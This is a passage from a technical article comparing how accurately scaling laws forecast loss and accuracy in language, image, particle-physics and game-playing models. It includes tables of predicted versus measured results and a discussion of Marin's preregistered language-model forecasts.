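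That count describes how well curves fit, so it does not mean that 61% of forecasts would fail badly. Averaging over tasks can also hide irregularities in individual tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that average accuracy on five language tests followed a single curve against loss, across model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited dataset. Loss may be good enough for a developer who wants a general measure of quality.

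A close fit still doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tracked one model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage. A curve based on loss fitted early training well but overestimated accuracy by about 9 percentage points after 18 times as many steps. A curve based on a measure tailored to the task was off by 0.3 points.

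ImageNet accuracy has been easy to forecast by these standards. The 2025 CLIP and MaMMUT forecasts missed by 0.4 and 1.7 points, though they extrapolated much less far than the GSM8K forecast. Small CLIP models already score far above chance on ImageNet, so forecasters can extrapolate from their scores. Forecasts of language accuracy have not been more accurate than those for images, which suggests that language is not simply a more predictable domain.

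Loss can also be measured more precisely than ImageNet accuracy. Li and colleagues measured loss on 30 million tokens of text, each given a graded score, while ImageNet accuracy comes from 50,000 answers marked right or wrong. Two CLIP runs with identical settings differed by 0.4 points.

### Loss outside language

The opposite test keeps loss as the metric but changes the domain. The best example is *Predict before you train*, which trained transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, into 210 categories. This task is much closer to image classification than to writing text. The researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 small runs and then trained five larger models, with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

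They later fine-tuned those models to recognize jets from top quarks. In the last column below, a model accepts half of the real top-quark jets, and the figure is the number of other jets it sees for each one it wrongly accepts:

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Top-quark accuracy | Other jets per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | 94.31% | 616 |
| 35 million | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | 94.30% | 606 |
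| 67 million | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | 94.34% | 618 |
| 126 million | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | 94.34% | 631 |
| 397 million | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | 94.33% | 651 |

The largest error in predicted loss was 0.66%. The fitted constants give a loss of about 0.84 for the best small run, so that error was about 9% of the predicted improvement over that run. For the largest model, the error was about 2% of the predicted improvement. Loss was therefore as predictable here as in language, even though values from 0 to about 0.2 for the irreducible loss fitted almost equally well.

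Loss fell by 3.5%, but accuracy barely changed. The differences in accuracy between the five models are about as large as the sampling error of a test with 400,000 jets. The false-alarm measure improved, but unevenly. Someone judging the larger models by accuracy alone would have concluded that scaling had stopped working.

The loss forecast may look more accurate than it was because the researchers measured loss on training batches. The small runs never repeated a jet, but the larger models went through the dataset about 2.8 times, so they were scored on many jets they had already trained on.

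In early work on images and video, Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws with floors to the loss of generative models (*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, 2020). The loss curves were as smooth as those for language. When the researchers fine-tuned the image models to classify ImageNet pictures, classification kept improving even as the generative loss levelled off. They mainly fitted completed runs, so their results show that loss can be regular outside language but are weaker evidence that forecasts would succeed.

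Game-playing agents partly support the same explanation. For NetHack agents that imitate recorded games, scaling laws forecast loss almost perfectly and game score less accurately. But loss is not always the better measure. In Connect Four, the networks' Elo rose steadily with size, while their error on positions from random games barely changed. A useful metric has to keep changing over the whole range of models, and the test data has to resemble the training data. Loss on held-out text usually meets both conditions.

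### Where the domain still matters

Some differences would remain even if everyone forecast loss, and the first is repeated data. Many of the language runs behind these fits used large supplies of text, whereas the longest LAION-2B runs repeated their images about 15 times and the large MaMMUT run about nine times. Repetition can make a larger model perform worse than a curve fitted to fresh data predicts, whatever the metric. This difference in data supply could disappear if language models run short of new text. Modest repetition also need not make a forecast inaccurate, since the particle-physics forecast held through 2.8 passes over its data.

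Benchmark ceilings are harder to classify. The ImageNet ceiling probably comes from the test, since the same models kept improving on ObjectNet. Language-model loss must have a floor too, but researchers have so far tested their language formulas well above it, where the curve is still falling steadily. Language's advantage may therefore come partly from being earlier on the curve. If language models approached the floor, the uncertainty about where it lies, between 1.14 and 1.75, would matter a great deal.

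Self-play provides the strongest case for a real difference between domains. A language model's training text stays the same as the model improves, but an AlphaZero agent produces its own training games, so its opponents and the correct value of a position change as it gets better. In Oware and Checkers, playing strength fell once networks passed a certain size. A different metric would not have removed this reversal, because the larger agents lost to smaller ones. Results for Hex were regular, though, so self-play doesn't always prevent good forecasts.

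The number of runs also matters. Li and colleagues' main grid contains 404 combinations of model size and data, compared with 29 runs in the 2022 CLIP study. When they fitted Farseer only to models with up to 1.9 billion parameters, its loss predictions for 6.4-billion-parameter models were off by 0.60%. Including models with up to 5.4 billion parameters reduced the error to 0.06%. A denser set of runs might have improved the CLIP forecasts too.

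To separate these causes more cleanly, researchers could train CLIP models on enough distinct images to avoid heavy repetition, keep the batch size fixed so that losses are comparable, and forecast both the loss and the zero-shot accuracy of a larger model. If only the accuracy forecast failed, the metric would be the cause.

### Distances and forward forecasts

The next table orders the main forecasts by distance. The Delphi figure is a rough estimate that assumes loss falls by about 0.6 over the 300-fold increase in compute, as the Skaling formula suggests for its own runs.

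| Forecast | Quantity | Compute relative to the largest fitted run | Miss as a share of the forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-g/14 | Accuracy | 1.5 times | over 60% |
| CLIP L/14 | Accuracy | 4 times | a third |
| MaMMUT L/14 | Accuracy | 4 times | two thirds |
| Agents in single-player games | Elo | 100 times | a sixth |
| Largest particle-physics model | Loss | 113 times | 2% |
| Largest Delphi model | Loss | 300 times | under 1% |

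The longest extrapolations had the smallest errors relative to the predicted gain, partly because that gain is larger for longer extrapolations. Length therefore can't explain why the CLIP forecasts had larger absolute errors. However, nobody has tested forecasts for image-text models over extrapolations as long as those now common for language-model loss.

Forecasts made before the result was known are rare in vision, games and language. In vision, the clearest is the one for ViT-g/14. The forecast for ViT-G/14 counts only in part because the model's training differed from the plan. None of the game studies seems to have published a forecast in advance. For language, Marin has provided at least three public tests, starting with Delphi.

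The second was a 129-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports a forecast loss of 2.252, and the run reportedly finished with a lower loss. Although a lower loss is better for the model, it is still a forecasting error, and the size of that error matters for judging the scaling law.

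Marin's third test is a training run for a model with 535 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, archived the project's official forecast on 25 August 2026, along with one of their own. By 24 September the run was 14.6% complete, and the official scaling law had missed the loss by an average of 0.058 at the 14 checkpoints since the forecast. On a loss of 2.3, that would be 2.5%, more than ten times Delphi's error. Li and Liu's forecast missed by 0.022, but it also used measurements from the first 3.8% of the run. Without those measurements, their method missed by 0.079. These errors come from early in training, so the official forecast's error on the final loss could be smaller or larger.
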